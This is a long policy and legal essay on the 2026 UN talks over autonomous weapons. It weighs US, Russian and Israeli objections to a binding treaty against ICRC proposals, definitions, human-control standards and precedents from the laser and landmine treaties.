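In 2019 the expert group agreed that humanitarian law "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not machines". The United States relies heavily on this sentence. Its military's law-of-war manual concludes that the law "does not require weapons to make legal determinations". On this view, the legal question is whether the person who launched a drone had good reason to expect that it would hit only lawful targets, not whether the drone itself can obey the principle of distinction.

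The Red Cross also starts from the premise that a person carries the legal duties, but it reaches a different conclusion. It argues that this person must be able to foresee roughly what the weapon will do. But the weapon's stored profile only describes a class of objects by shape, heat or radar signature, and the user has not chosen a specific one. The profile also records only what an object looks like, while the object's legal status may depend on how people are using it at the time. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus looks the same throughout, and a soldier who has just decided to surrender also looks the same as before to most sensors.

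The ICRC's August paper defended one rule that was already in the draft text and asked for two more:

- **Unforeseeable effects:** nobody may use an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires.
- **People:** nobody may develop or use one that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers, or whose target profile represents people.
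- **Target type:** users may direct these weapons only at objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Objects that become targets through their use, purpose or location, like the bus, would be off limits.

The ban on targeting people and the limit on target types would go beyond existing law, as the ICRC acknowledged. The opponents are therefore right that some new rules would forbid attacks that are now lawful. In defence of the ban, the ICRC said it "finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It was concerned about civilians and about wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom the law also protects. It also warned that such weapons could spread to police work and that states or armed groups might misuse them. An earlier version of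 the draft included the limit on target types, but later versions did not.

The United States argues that the law already has a test for relying on a machine. Under the 2023 draft articles, a combatant who relies on autonomous functions must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. Releasing a weapon with no idea what it would hit would fail this test, but using a well-tested weapon in a place without civilians would pass, even if it targeted people. The draft articles also accept using autonomous weapons to deny enemy forces access to a location that is itself a military objective. A sentry gun covering a closed military zone could therefore be lawful under the American text, but it would be illegal under the ICRC's.

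In legal terms, the choice is between a standard, such as "drive at a safe speed", and a rule, such as "50 kilometres an hour". The rule forbids some safe driving, but drivers know in advance what it requires and the police can check it. The American test is a sensible standard, but it sets no minimum, and the data on expected performance will usually be secret. Its terms "good faith" and "due diligence" are also about as open to interpretation as the language the opponents reject. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that all three governments opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Russia complained that it was subjective.

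The case for a new rule depends on how many wrongful attacks it would prevent and how many useful lawful ones. Nobody has published figures on either. Of the ICRC's two additions, the limit on target types seems easier to defend because it would prevent fewer useful lawful attacks. The systems Washington cites as proof of responsible practice mostly fire at missiles and other projectiles, which are military by nature, so the rule would still allow those systems.

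The expert group's last week of drafting produced some evidence against the opponents. The final report of 4 September left out the clause on unforeseeable effects, which the ICRC regarded as a statement of existing law, derived from the prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Brazil complained that the text "fell short of recognizing obligations derived from existing IHL", and regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Austria attributed the late changes to "a few delegations" without naming them. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told Reuters that the United States and Russia had watered the text down.

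A government that thinks the law already forbids such weapons should be able to accept a sentence saying so, especially in a non-binding report. It could reasonably refuse because new words can change an old rule. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, forbids weapons whose effects "cannot be limited" but does not use the word "anticipated" in that rule, so a cautious lawyer might fear a stricter test. But a government that makes this objection concedes that the sentence would add something to existing law.

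### Legal review before a weapon enters service

Postnikov singled out Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires its parties to review new weapons, as especially important for military AI. In these reviews, lawyers examine the weapon's design, test results and intended use. They can approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it on conditions, such as not using it in towns.

The United States is not a party to the treaty, but its procedure is more demanding than those of most states that are. Under the system it described in 2024, senior defence officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Legal and safety reviews are also required. The military must test the weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, then monitor them for changes that might cause failures. The case for relying on review would be fairly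 good if every government did this.

Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties, but most apparently have no standing procedure for the legal review of new weapons. Researchers who have looked for such procedures have usually found them in a few dozen states at most. Each state reviews its own weapons and rarely publishes the results, and no international body collects them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review was careful or a formality.

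The opponents can reply that these states are failing to follow an existing rule, and that a second rule would not make them more diligent. This is a good answer for states inside the treaty, but a weaker one for the United States and Israel, which never accepted Article 36. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) carefully describes reviews as a legal obligation "for many states". A protocol with a review clause would create a treaty duty for two of the three governments that say new law would add nothing.

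It is also unclear whether a software update requires a fresh review under Article 36. The article refers to a "new" weapon, but an update can change how a drone recognises targets without changing any of its parts. Ireland regretted that the September report no longer included language on reviewing modified systems. The American delegate also said the group needed more time to consider "when and how modifications of the systems should be reviewed". So the United States, one of the governments that call the law sufficient, accepts that an important part of it is unclear for these weapons, though it would settle the matter through guidance.

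Legal review is also limited, however diligent it is, because lawyers assess a type of weapon for its normal use. They cannot assess the valley where a commander will release it two years later, or the traffic on the road that day, so the commander must still make that judgement.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Critics say autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap, in which a machine kills civilians and no one is responsible. Edwards cites Human Rights Watch among those who have warned of this. Opponents of binding limits deny that the gap exists, but the two sides are partly talking about different kinds of responsibility.

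The United States correctly argues that a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whoever or whatever selects the target. If an army's drone destroys a hospital in violation of humanitarian law, the state has committed a wrongful act and owes reparation. But this responsibility is hard to enforce because few victims can bring a foreign government before a court. That was already true of artillery and bombing, and none of the ICRC's additions would change it. If an armed group uses the weapon, there may be no responsible state to pursue.

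Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to attack civilians "intentionally". If an officer sends out a weapon to destroy tanks and it hits a school bus, the officer did not intend that. Prosecutors might argue that the officer was reckless. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo. Criminal lawyers disagree about whether the International Criminal Court could do the same, and the United States, Russia and Israel are not members of that court anyway. The doctrine of command responsibility does not solve the problem, because it punishes superiors for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and a drone cannot commit a crime.

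Opponents can fairly reply that war has always produced civilian deaths that are nobody's crime, as when a gunner fires in good faith on bad coordinates. The United States adds that the weapon's logs could make investigations easier. In 2020 it also listed ways to keep people accountable: a clear chain of command, military discipline, rigorous testing, training, and written procedures for using the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the September text to require oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so the two are closer on how to ensure accountability than they appear from their slogans.

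Still, autonomy probably makes criminal cases harder. The decision that led to the deaths may be spread among the people who chose the training data, set the recognition threshold, approved the tests and drew the search area, and each of them can blame the others. A treaty with definite limits might help, but one that only repeated general principles would not. If the rules allowed a commander to release a weapon for two hours and the log showed that it ran for five, a military court could punish the breach without proving that anyone meant to kill civilians.

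### A loitering munition over farmland

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives onto it. Suppose a commander expects enemy armour to cross a stretch of farmland sometime during the day. The area measures twenty kilometres by twenty and includes two villages. The commander releases a munition programmed to search for up to six hours and attack tanks and other tracked armoured vehicles. Jamming prevents anyone from watching its video or recalling it.

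Existing law already imposes demanding duties on this commander. Under the principle of distinction, the commander must have good reason to think that whatever matches the profile in that area will be enemy armour. Tractors and excavators also have tracks, and some armies build ambulances, which the law protects, on the same chassis as their troop carriers. Proportionality requires the commander to weigh the possible civilian harm everywhere the munition might strike, since the munition will not do so. A strike on a tank that may endanger no civilians in an open field could kill a family in a village street. The duty to take precautions means choosing a smaller area, a shorter time or a different weapon where feasible. The American submission gives "adjusting the locations where or times when systems operate" as an example.

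A commander who could exclude the villages without losing any military advantage, but did not, would probably be breaking existing law. The duty to call off an attack helps less, because it applies when it becomes apparent that the target is the wrong one, and nobody could find that out during the six hours. A cruise missile in flight may be just as impossible to recall, but a person chose its target before launch.

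The risk of a mistaken strike grows the longer the weapon is active. In a hypothetical case, twenty civilian vehicles an hour pass under the sensor, it misidentifies one in 500 as armour, and no real tank turns up first. The chance of a mistaken strike is then about 4 percent over one hour and about 21 percent over six. Humanitarian law sets no numerical limit on this risk, so two conscientious commanders could decide differently based on the same numbers.

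| Subject of a new rule | What existing law requires in this case | What the rule would add |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Exclude the villages if that is feasible | A duty to set boundaries for every mission, or a ban on searching populated areas |
| Duration | Shorten the search if that is feasible | A duty to set a time limit, or a fixed maximum |
| Target type | Attack only military objectives | Nothing for tanks, which are military by nature; a ban if the profile included lorries or buses |
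| Targeting of people | Spare civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering | Nothing, because vehicles trigger the strike, although their crews would die |

The ICRC's two additions would therefore leave this attack lawful. The limits on area and time would restrict it, but how much depends on the drafting. Maat for Peace, an Egyptian organisation that attended the September meeting, asked for precise limits on time, area and target type, but neither it nor the ICRC's August paper gave a number of hours or kilometres. The opponents' claim that new rules would be redundant is most convincing against a clause that merely required commanders to limit the duration, which would add little to the precautions the US already recognises. Even that clause would add something, because the US text lists such limits among precautions that a commander "may" find feasible, whereas a treaty could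 require them for every mission and have commanders record them.

A fixed maximum would restrict commanders more, but it would also forbid some searches that put no civilians at risk. If the villagers had left and the roads were empty, a six-hour search might endanger nobody, yet a two-hour cap would still forbid it. As part of the military case for autonomy, the United States argues that new bans could endanger civilians by pushing armies back to cruder weapons. In this example, the commander might instead shell the whole road when the tanks appeared, or might wait for a drone with a working video link, and the cap's effect on civilians would depend on that choice.

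### Blinding lasers and landmines

States have faced this argument before. When they discussed lasers designed to blind soldiers, humanitarian law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, so one could have said that nothing more was needed. In 1988 the US Army concluded in a legal review that using lasers against soldiers would be lawful. Seven years later the parties to the Convention adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and the United States, Russia and Israel all eventually accepted it. The Army's review had worked as intended, but because a legal review can only apply existing law, it approved a weapon that governments later decided they did not want anyone to have.

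The opponents can fairly say that the cases differ. The laser protocol bans one narrow kind of weapon, defined by the injury it inflicts, and armies gave up little by accepting it. Autonomy is a way of controlling many kinds of weapon and causes no particular injury. This difference supports Washington's remark that nobody has shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious. But the protocol also requires armies to take precautions against permanently blinding people when they use other lasers, which makes it a small version of the two-tier approach.

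Landmines are a closer comparison, because a mine also waits for something to set it off after the person who laid it has left. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people uses the wording of the mine treaties, which define an anti-personnel mine as one designed to be exploded by the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". The principle of distinction applied to mines from the start, so laying them on a path that only villagers used was already unlawful. States still adopted a protocol on mines in 1980 and tightened it in 1996.

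The 1996 rules on landmines limit both area and time. Armies must fence, mark and monitor the ground where they lay long-lasting anti-personnel mines. If they scatter such mines from aircraft or artillery, at least 90 percent must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. The United States, Israel and Russia all accepted these figures. They have therefore agreed at least once that general humanitarian law needed numerical limits for a weapon that strikes without anyone choosing the victim.

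By 1996, mines had been killing and maiming civilians for decades, so negotiators could see which limits would help. Autonomous weapons have no comparable record, so the precedent cannot show where their limits should be. But it refutes the general claim that specific rules add nothing to humanitarian law. It may also indicate which rules these three governments could accept. They accepted the limits of 1996, but none of them joined the treaty that banned anti-personnel mines outright a year later. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states joined that treaty but have since left because they fear Russia.

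## The argument that a treaty would be premature

Kommersant's phrase "premature and excessive" does not specify what the three governments think is missing. It could be an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, technology stable enough to regulate, or a shared idea of what human control requires. "Premature" also implies that waiting would help, which "disputed" would not. Waiting may fill a gap in knowledge, but it may not resolve a disagreement between governments that want different things.

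### Who says it is too early

The week after the expert group finished its work, the Convention's parties met to prepare for the Review Conference and gave their views on the next mandate. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate called a binding treaty the "gold standard" but said a "premature" one would hardly be effective if states with significant capabilities stayed out. More technical study would not solve that problem, because it depends on whether those states want to join.

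The United States came closest to making a real argument for waiting. Its delegate said that the group "simply needs more time" on some issues, and asked for a multi-year mandate, more sessions each year and specialist subgroups on legal and technical questions. This is consistent with Washington's request in November for five years. The delegate also wanted governments to share how they apply the law to these weapons, because technology and practice are changing fast. But the United States listed the agreed definition first among the group's achievements and called it flexible and clear, rather than complaining that a definition was missing.

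Russia's delegate saw no convincing arguments for "preventive" restrictions, which is partly a point about timing, since it implies that rules should wait for evidence of harm. He did not mention changing technology or ask for more work on human control, and said that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control for themselves. Israel's delegate called the report a significant milestone, stressed that it did not prejudge the nature of the group's recommendations, and offered to continue the discussion.

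India made the claim about technology more directly than the United States, Russia or Israel. Its delegate said that the technologies "continue to evolve rapidly", asked for enough time to deliberate, and warned against stigmatising the technologies. Russia's main public argument about timing remained Postnikov's objection to an "immediate" ban. The United States gave reasons for taking longer without calling a treaty premature.

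### The definition agreed in September

The expert group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On Friday evening its chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", which lets diplomats work past a deadline without formally missing it. That is probably why official accounts date the report to Friday, while AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday.

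Governments had argued for years about how to define autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, they were still divided in 2025 over the word "lethal", which China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping. The word matters because a definition limited to lethal weapons might leave out a drone that only destroys unmanned radars.

The international lawyer Aurel Sari analyses the agreed wording in paragraph 25 of the report in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The wording describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to recognise, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without the operator stepping in.

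On the last day, the chair, in den Bosch, read out the group's understanding of this paragraph, according to the United Nations transcript. Whether the paragraph covers a system depends on what the system can do, regardless of what it was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered definitions based on purpose or function but had not adopted them. He added that the paragraph as a whole covers any system with this capability, apparently even one that an army uses only against objects. So the four governments kept a reference to killing, but the chair's interpretation removed much of its effect. His statement is not binding, but Colombia and Ireland said the following week that future work should build on it.

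Sari considers the definition a mixed success. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's draft of 18 December, had referred to a "functionally integrated combination". Under that wording, Sari argues, a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that helps a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In some networks, sensors, software and launchers swap roles from one strike to the next, so it may be impossible to list in advance which parts make up the weapon. In den Bosch maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old.

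### Three test cases

An air-defence battery in automatic mode meets the definition because it finds, selects and fires on incoming missiles, and a crew that watches without pressing the stop button has not intervened. The Pentagon's own definition, which Conn (2016) quotes in an article for the Future of Life Institute, expressly includes weapons that operators supervise and can override. Such a battery can kill people, even though the missiles it is meant to stop have no crew. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew.

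A definition based on primary function might have left such batteries out. The current definition includes the same systems that Washington cites as proof of decades of lawful use. The definition itself prohibits nothing, but any rule for all autonomous weapons would apply to air defence, which helps to explain why governments that own such systems are so wary of every draft rule.

Whether the final text covers a drone that completes its attack after jamming cuts its radio link depends on what the operator did beforehand. If the operator marked one tank and the software only steered the drone to it, the text does not cover the drone. The text also seems to exclude attacks on a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have themselves identified, such as the chair's example of a particular formation. It therefore probably excludes a drone sent against a column of lorries that the operator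 had seen, even if the software chose which lorry to hit. If the operator only told the drone to look for tanks, the text does cover it, because the system then decides which tanks to attack.

Many drones may be able to work in both ways, and the text does not make clear whether they count as autonomous weapons. If the definition depends on capability, such a drone is an autonomous weapon even when an operator picks every target. If it depends on use, the drone becomes one only when it starts to search for targets itself. The paragraph refers to both capability and use, and the chair said only that its sentences are to be read "together and consistently".

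Software that proposes targets for human approval falls outside the definition as long as a person has to approve each strike. A two-second approval would be enough, because the definition depends only on whether someone intervenes, not how carefully. But if the army can switch off the approval step, the software and the launcher together can attack without it, and the capability test suggests that they fall within the definition. Sari adds that the definition, read literally, could cover parts of a network merely because they can contribute to an autonomous attack. A state might then have to put a sensor or an analysis program through the legal review for new weapons.

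So the definition gives usable answers for ordinary versions of all three systems. It is harder to apply to networks and to weapons with more than one mode, but governments already know enough about both to decide how to treat them. The December draft gave them room to do so, allowing for later changes to the definition and for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Turkey's statement on the last day indicates that the September text still left future understandings open.

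### What the report left out

The December draft can be compared with the September report as delegates described it the following week:

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable operation | Absent, but back in the chair's draft of 5 June 2026 | Absent |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Absent |
| Changes during a mission | The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | No equivalent limit |
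| Modified weapons | States should review changes that significantly affect targeting or expected effects | Absent |
| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |

The Washington Post published an investigation into these changes on 26 September. *Военный эксперт Коротченко* (2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, summarised it the next day. According to that summary, the Post reported that Russia and the United States had removed provisions on human control. Delegates had deleted requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation, for attention to ethical norms, and for people to check targets chosen by algorithms before an attack.

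Statements in the United Nations transcript confirm that the final text dropped the language on predictability, reliability and ethics. Ireland regretted the loss of all three, and Cuba listed much the same omissions. The wording on predictability had been removed and restored before. In January Human Rights Watch asked the chair to restore a sentence requiring effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Ireland said the June draft again recognised the need for predictability, reliability and traceability. Brazil was therefore wrong to say that every earlier version had contained such references, though right that the final one does not.

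The reported removal of a human check on targets is harder to confirm. The December draft did not require a person to approve each target. Such a rule would in effect have banned autonomous weapons, since under the agreed definition they attack without that approval. The draft did require a human assessment of legal obligations, and it limited how far a mission could change without human intervention. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement for people to authorise "material modifications to mission and target parameters". The Post may have meant a change like this, and the Russian summary may have made the claim broader.

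Israel also wanted cuts, although the Post's account, as summarised, names only Russia and the United States. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that, during the session, Israel's delegate proposed removing the sentence on legal and ethical assessment. He also wanted to replace the requirement that a human authorise changes during a mission with a ban on changes "in a way that would violate IHL". The ethical language and the authorisation requirement both disappeared. Other governments objected to the same paragraphs, so this does not prove that Israel was responsible, but it shows that Israel was more active in September than reports of the November conference suggest.

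Rossiyskaya Gazeta offered a more charitable explanation, citing unnamed experts who said that American and Russian lawyers may understand "ethical norms" differently and that the deletions could be part of a search for common terms. That is plausible for ethics, a vague word in a legal text, but much less convincing for the authorisation requirement, which states fairly precisely who must approve what.

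The report still recognises that people cannot transfer accountability to a machine, and it still includes measures against bias and other risks. The Red Cross welcomed the provision on accountability, but said the report mostly recalls general principles where soldiers and engineers need operational guidance. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text refers only to obligations each state already has. It added that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding treaty. Governments therefore disagree about the consequences of some of the wording they agreed on.

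### Human judgment and human control

American policy has long preferred the term "human judgment" to "human control". Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment hours before the weapon strikes, whereas control suggests power over what the weapon does after that decision, which may require a radio link, a recall button or a short time limit. A government that agrees only to require human judgment therefore keeps more freedom to use weapons that nobody can stop after launch.

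Reaching Critical Will reported that in 2025 the chair asked whether people could exercise judgment and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects its target. Israel still objected to the phrase "human judgment and control". Its delegate told the September session that coupling the words suggests continuous supervision, whereas people can also exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its settings and the planning of a mission. The chair changed the phrase to "control and human judgment", which Israel and Britain supported.

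Pakistan thought the new word order did more than remove an ambiguity. Its delegate warned that if "human" describes only judgment, a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself. Finland said in the same debate that the "onboard intelligence and self-control of the system" could abort an attack after people no longer could. Finland's engineering point is reasonable, but it also shows that Pakistan's reading was not far-fetched.

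States then disputed what people must be able to do after launch. Ireland proposed that they remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, only that someone be able to act on a new judgment if changed circumstances meant the law required one. The law already requires constant care to spare civilians, so Norway thought a decision made before activation would sometimes be enough, but not always.

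According to Pakistan's delegate, the United States proposed that people should give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. Pakistan welcomed this but thought it left a gap. The delegate distinguished care, "a standard of conduct", from capacity, "an ability to act". If the duty is only to act with care, a careful commander has met it regardless of what the weapon was able to do.

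The choice of standard matters for the loitering munition over farmland, which its commander releases for six hours and cannot recall. Under a standard of care, the attack may be lawful if the commander had good reason at launch to expect only enemy armour in the area. Under Ireland's standard, the commander would also need some way to respond if refugees began to use the road in the third hour. Without a radio link, that might require a much shorter search or a weapon that shuts itself down.

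Governments were closer to agreement than their slogans suggest. Norway, Pakistan and the Red Cross all said they were not asking for constant direct control. The Red Cross wants people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which does not require them to steer the weapon. The remaining dispute was over whether someone must be able to act when circumstances change after launch, and by September everyone at the talks understood that question well.

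Israel objected on principle. Its delegate said that human control and judgment are not "a standalone rule of IHL" but possible means of complying with it, and asked for the measures in the text to apply only "where appropriate". Another five years of technical work would be unlikely to change Israel's view, because it objects to the rule itself.

### Whether the open questions must come first

Supporters of a treaty accept that the text is incomplete. In September 2025, a group of 42 states called the chair's draft "a work in progress" but considered it enough to start negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research. After the cuts a year later, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the final report. Norway told the preparatory meeting that governments should settle the remaining issues during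 negotiations, while specialists met in parallel.

Norway's model was the Convention's own work on explosive remnants of war. In December 2002 the parties told their expert group to negotiate "an instrument" on the subject, and by November 2003 they had adopted a binding protocol by consensus. The United States and Russia later joined it. For the opponents' purposes, it is a better precedent than the treaties negotiated without them, though its subject was easier. The protocol qualifies many of its duties with words such as "where feasible" and deals mainly with clearing up after a war, while limits on autonomous weapons would affect how armies fight.

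The treaty on cluster munitions fits the fifteen months that Bonnie Docherty mentioned, since governments launched the process in Oslo in February 2007 and adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008. They began without an agreed definition. They had committed only to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", and they argued until the end about which ones those were. The final definition exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can detect and engage a single target and meets conditions on weight and self-destruction. Negotiators thus agreed on a technical definition under a deadline, and part of it concerned sensors that pick out targets. The United States, Russia and Israel did not join, so the example shows that a treaty can be negotiated quickly but not that these three would accept it.

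Supporters also say that waiting is harmful because armies already use such weapons. According to Kommersant, the head of Brazil's delegation told the November conference that these were not weapons of the future and that the rules were coming too late. Ireland had said in September that armies were increasingly using them on the battlefield. Once an army has bought a weapon and trained with it, its government has more to lose from a ban.

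An opponent of a treaty could answer that governments should wait because early use will show which limits protect civilians. This answer would be stronger if governments published what they learned. The American proposal to exchange information would help a little, but the exchange would be voluntary. The United States also cannot easily claim that autonomy itself is too new to regulate, since it has cited decades of lawful use. Its case is stronger for newer weapons that rely on machine learning.

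Changing technology is a good reason not to write detailed test standards into a treaty, because they could soon be out of date. It is a weaker objection to limits on where, for how long and against what a weapon may operate, because those limits do not depend on how the software works. The agreed definition does not name any technology. The technology will still be changing in 2031, so anyone who relies on this argument needs to explain when it would stop applying. The United States named topics for further study but did not say what result would make it ready to negotiate a treaty.

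The September report shows that states agree on some points, and the Americans did not claim otherwise. Important parts remain open, partly because delegations removed text that would have settled them. The December draft, for example, included a provision for states to review significant modifications to autonomous weapons, and its introduction described the wording as a provisional consensus. The group adopted a report without that provision, and within a week the American delegate was asking for more time on the same subject.

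This does not show bad faith. The same introduction said that nothing was settled until everything was, and nothing in the record shows that the United States asked for that deletion. A government may also discover a real problem late. Extra months could help with the technical question of how large a software change must be to require a new review. They would help much less with predictability or human authorisation during a mission, where the objection was to having a rule at all. The cuts also leave more work for anyone drafting an instrument by 2028, who will have to reopen these subjects with governments that have already rejected the earlier wording and can veto the next one.

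## The preference for non-binding rules and for a forum with a veto

Only the United States proposed a detailed alternative to a treaty, while Russia and Israel mainly offered to continue discussions. All three wanted the work to stay in Geneva, where any of them could block it.

### The American offer

The American paper of 4 November would have kept the expert group at work until about 2031 to produce a non-binding instrument. The extra sessions and specialist subgroups that Washington wanted made this a substantial programme of work, but the proposed result was not new. In December 2021, eleven days before the previous Review Conference, an American official rejected a "legally-binding instrument" and proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021).

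The American position had been softer in between. In March 2023 a State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiating a treaty amid "such fundamental divergences" was "likely to fail". The spokesperson said states should first clarify what existing law requires, starting from a text the United States had proposed in 2022 with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The expert group could then "responsibly develop" a treaty. The 2026 paper kept the first stage but dropped the treaty, even though the group had by then narrowed one of the divergences by agreeing on a definition.

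The United States already had a voluntary text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched at a conference in The Hague in February 2023 and revised that November. Governments that endorse it agree to review the legality of their military AI, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, train operators and test systems throughout their working life. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The declaration covers all military AI, including software that does not fire weapons, and sets no limits on what weapons may target or on where and for how long they may operate.

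By the end of 2024, 58 governments had endorsed the declaration, but Russia had not. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn it, and it has no expiry date. But American enthusiasm for such texts has faded. At a later summit in the same series, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about a third of the governments present endorsed a new voluntary declaration, but the United States did not.

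The stricter American rules are domestic. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, requires the approvals and tests that Washington describes to other governments. It also requires that an autonomous weapon be able to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask the operator. This comes close to the limits on time and area that treaty supporters want, except that the commander sets the limits.

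The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack do not need the senior approvals. The deputy secretary of defence can waive those approvals, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported in November 2026 that the Pentagon had set up its own autonomous weapons working group, and presented this alongside the American preference for leaving controls to each state. The Guardian may have meant the existing Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 directive had created nearly four years earlier. That group's staff advise the officials who approve weapons but cannot block a weapon themselves.

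The directive still seems to be in force. When OpenAI described its Pentagon contract in February 2026, the wording it published cited the January 2023 version. Nothing the US said in Geneva that autumn suggested a replacement.

### What Russia and Israel accept

All three governments accept the eleven guiding principles that the Convention's parties adopted in 2019. The principles cover humanitarian law and accountability, and call for legal reviews, a responsible chain of human command, protection against hacking and theft, and risk assessment while a weapon is being designed and tested. Another principle is that peaceful uses of the technology should not be hampered. None of the eleven sets a specific limit that a soldier could violate.

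The last of the 2019 principles describes the Convention as an appropriate framework because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations. In September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate also praised the Convention for allowing a "reasonable balance" between humanitarian concerns and states' legitimate defence interests through consensus decisions. He complained that some countries and campaigners used humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to push for prohibitions. Russia can point out that supporters of binding limits accepted the 2019 wording too.

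In 2023 the three governments joined a consensus on the expert group's report. According to Digital Watch's summary, it called on states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and not to deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. The second tier of the proposed treaty covers much the same subjects. Governments that accept such limits as good practice but refuse them as duties must care a good deal about legal form. They also object to content, as Israel's attempts to cut the draft in September 2026 showed, but general wording in a voluntary text has caused them little trouble.

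Russia leaves the rest to each government. It has told the expert group that its defence ministry approved a concept in 2022 for weapons that use AI, but other states cannot check how Russian commanders apply it. Israel likewise treats human judgment as one of several means a state may choose. Neither government has proposed what further talks should produce or set out a deadline for them, so both offer less than the United States does.

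### What voluntary rules can do

Governments can agree on a voluntary text quickly and use it at once. More than forty states endorsed the political declaration within nine months of its launch. A protocol to the Convention enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in October 1995, took effect in July 1998, and the United States accepted it in January 2009. American treaties normally need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, so a president who favoured a protocol on autonomous weapons might still be unable to ratify it.

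Voluntary rules are also easier to update if the technology makes them obsolete. The declaration shows that governments can remove commitments just as easily. The first version said that states should keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nine months later, governments could drop that sentence from the revised version without any parliament's approval.

The usual argument for voluntary rules is that military powers will accept them when they would refuse a treaty, but the record is mixed. Russia rejected the American declaration. Everyone accepted the 2019 principles, but reaching that agreement meant leaving them with very little content. Nobody has yet produced a voluntary text that is both specific about autonomous weapons and acceptable to Russia.

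Each army can also interpret non-binding guidance for itself. Two governments can promise "appropriate" human judgment and truthfully report that they kept the promise, even if one allows a munition to search for an hour and the other for a day. Opponents of a treaty could rightly say that the same could happen under a vaguely worded protocol, so legal force adds most when the rule is precise.

### When a government rewrites its policy

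Suppose that a government has limited loitering munitions to two hours of searching. In the middle of a war, its defence minister wants to allow ten. What the minister has to do depends on where the two-hour limit is written:

| Where the limit is | What the minister must do | What follows outside the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| National directive | Sign a new version, perhaps a secret one | Parliament or the press may object if they find out; other states have no legal complaint about the change itself |
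| Political declaration | The same, and decide whether to tell the other endorsers | Other governments can complain about a broken promise |
| Protocol to the Convention | Give notice of withdrawal and wait a year, or until the war ends if it is still going on then | Any longer search before that breaches the treaty, and the state is responsible for the breach |

Humanitarian law still applies to each attack in all three cases. The cases differ in the extra limit, and the waiting period makes that difference large. Under Article 9 of the Convention, a state must give a year's notice to withdraw, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The minister in the example therefore could not lawfully drop the limit during the war that made it inconvenient.

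The minister could still break a protocol. The Convention has no inspectors and no court, and other governments might never learn how long a munition had searched. But a protocol would give military lawyers a reason to refuse the order.

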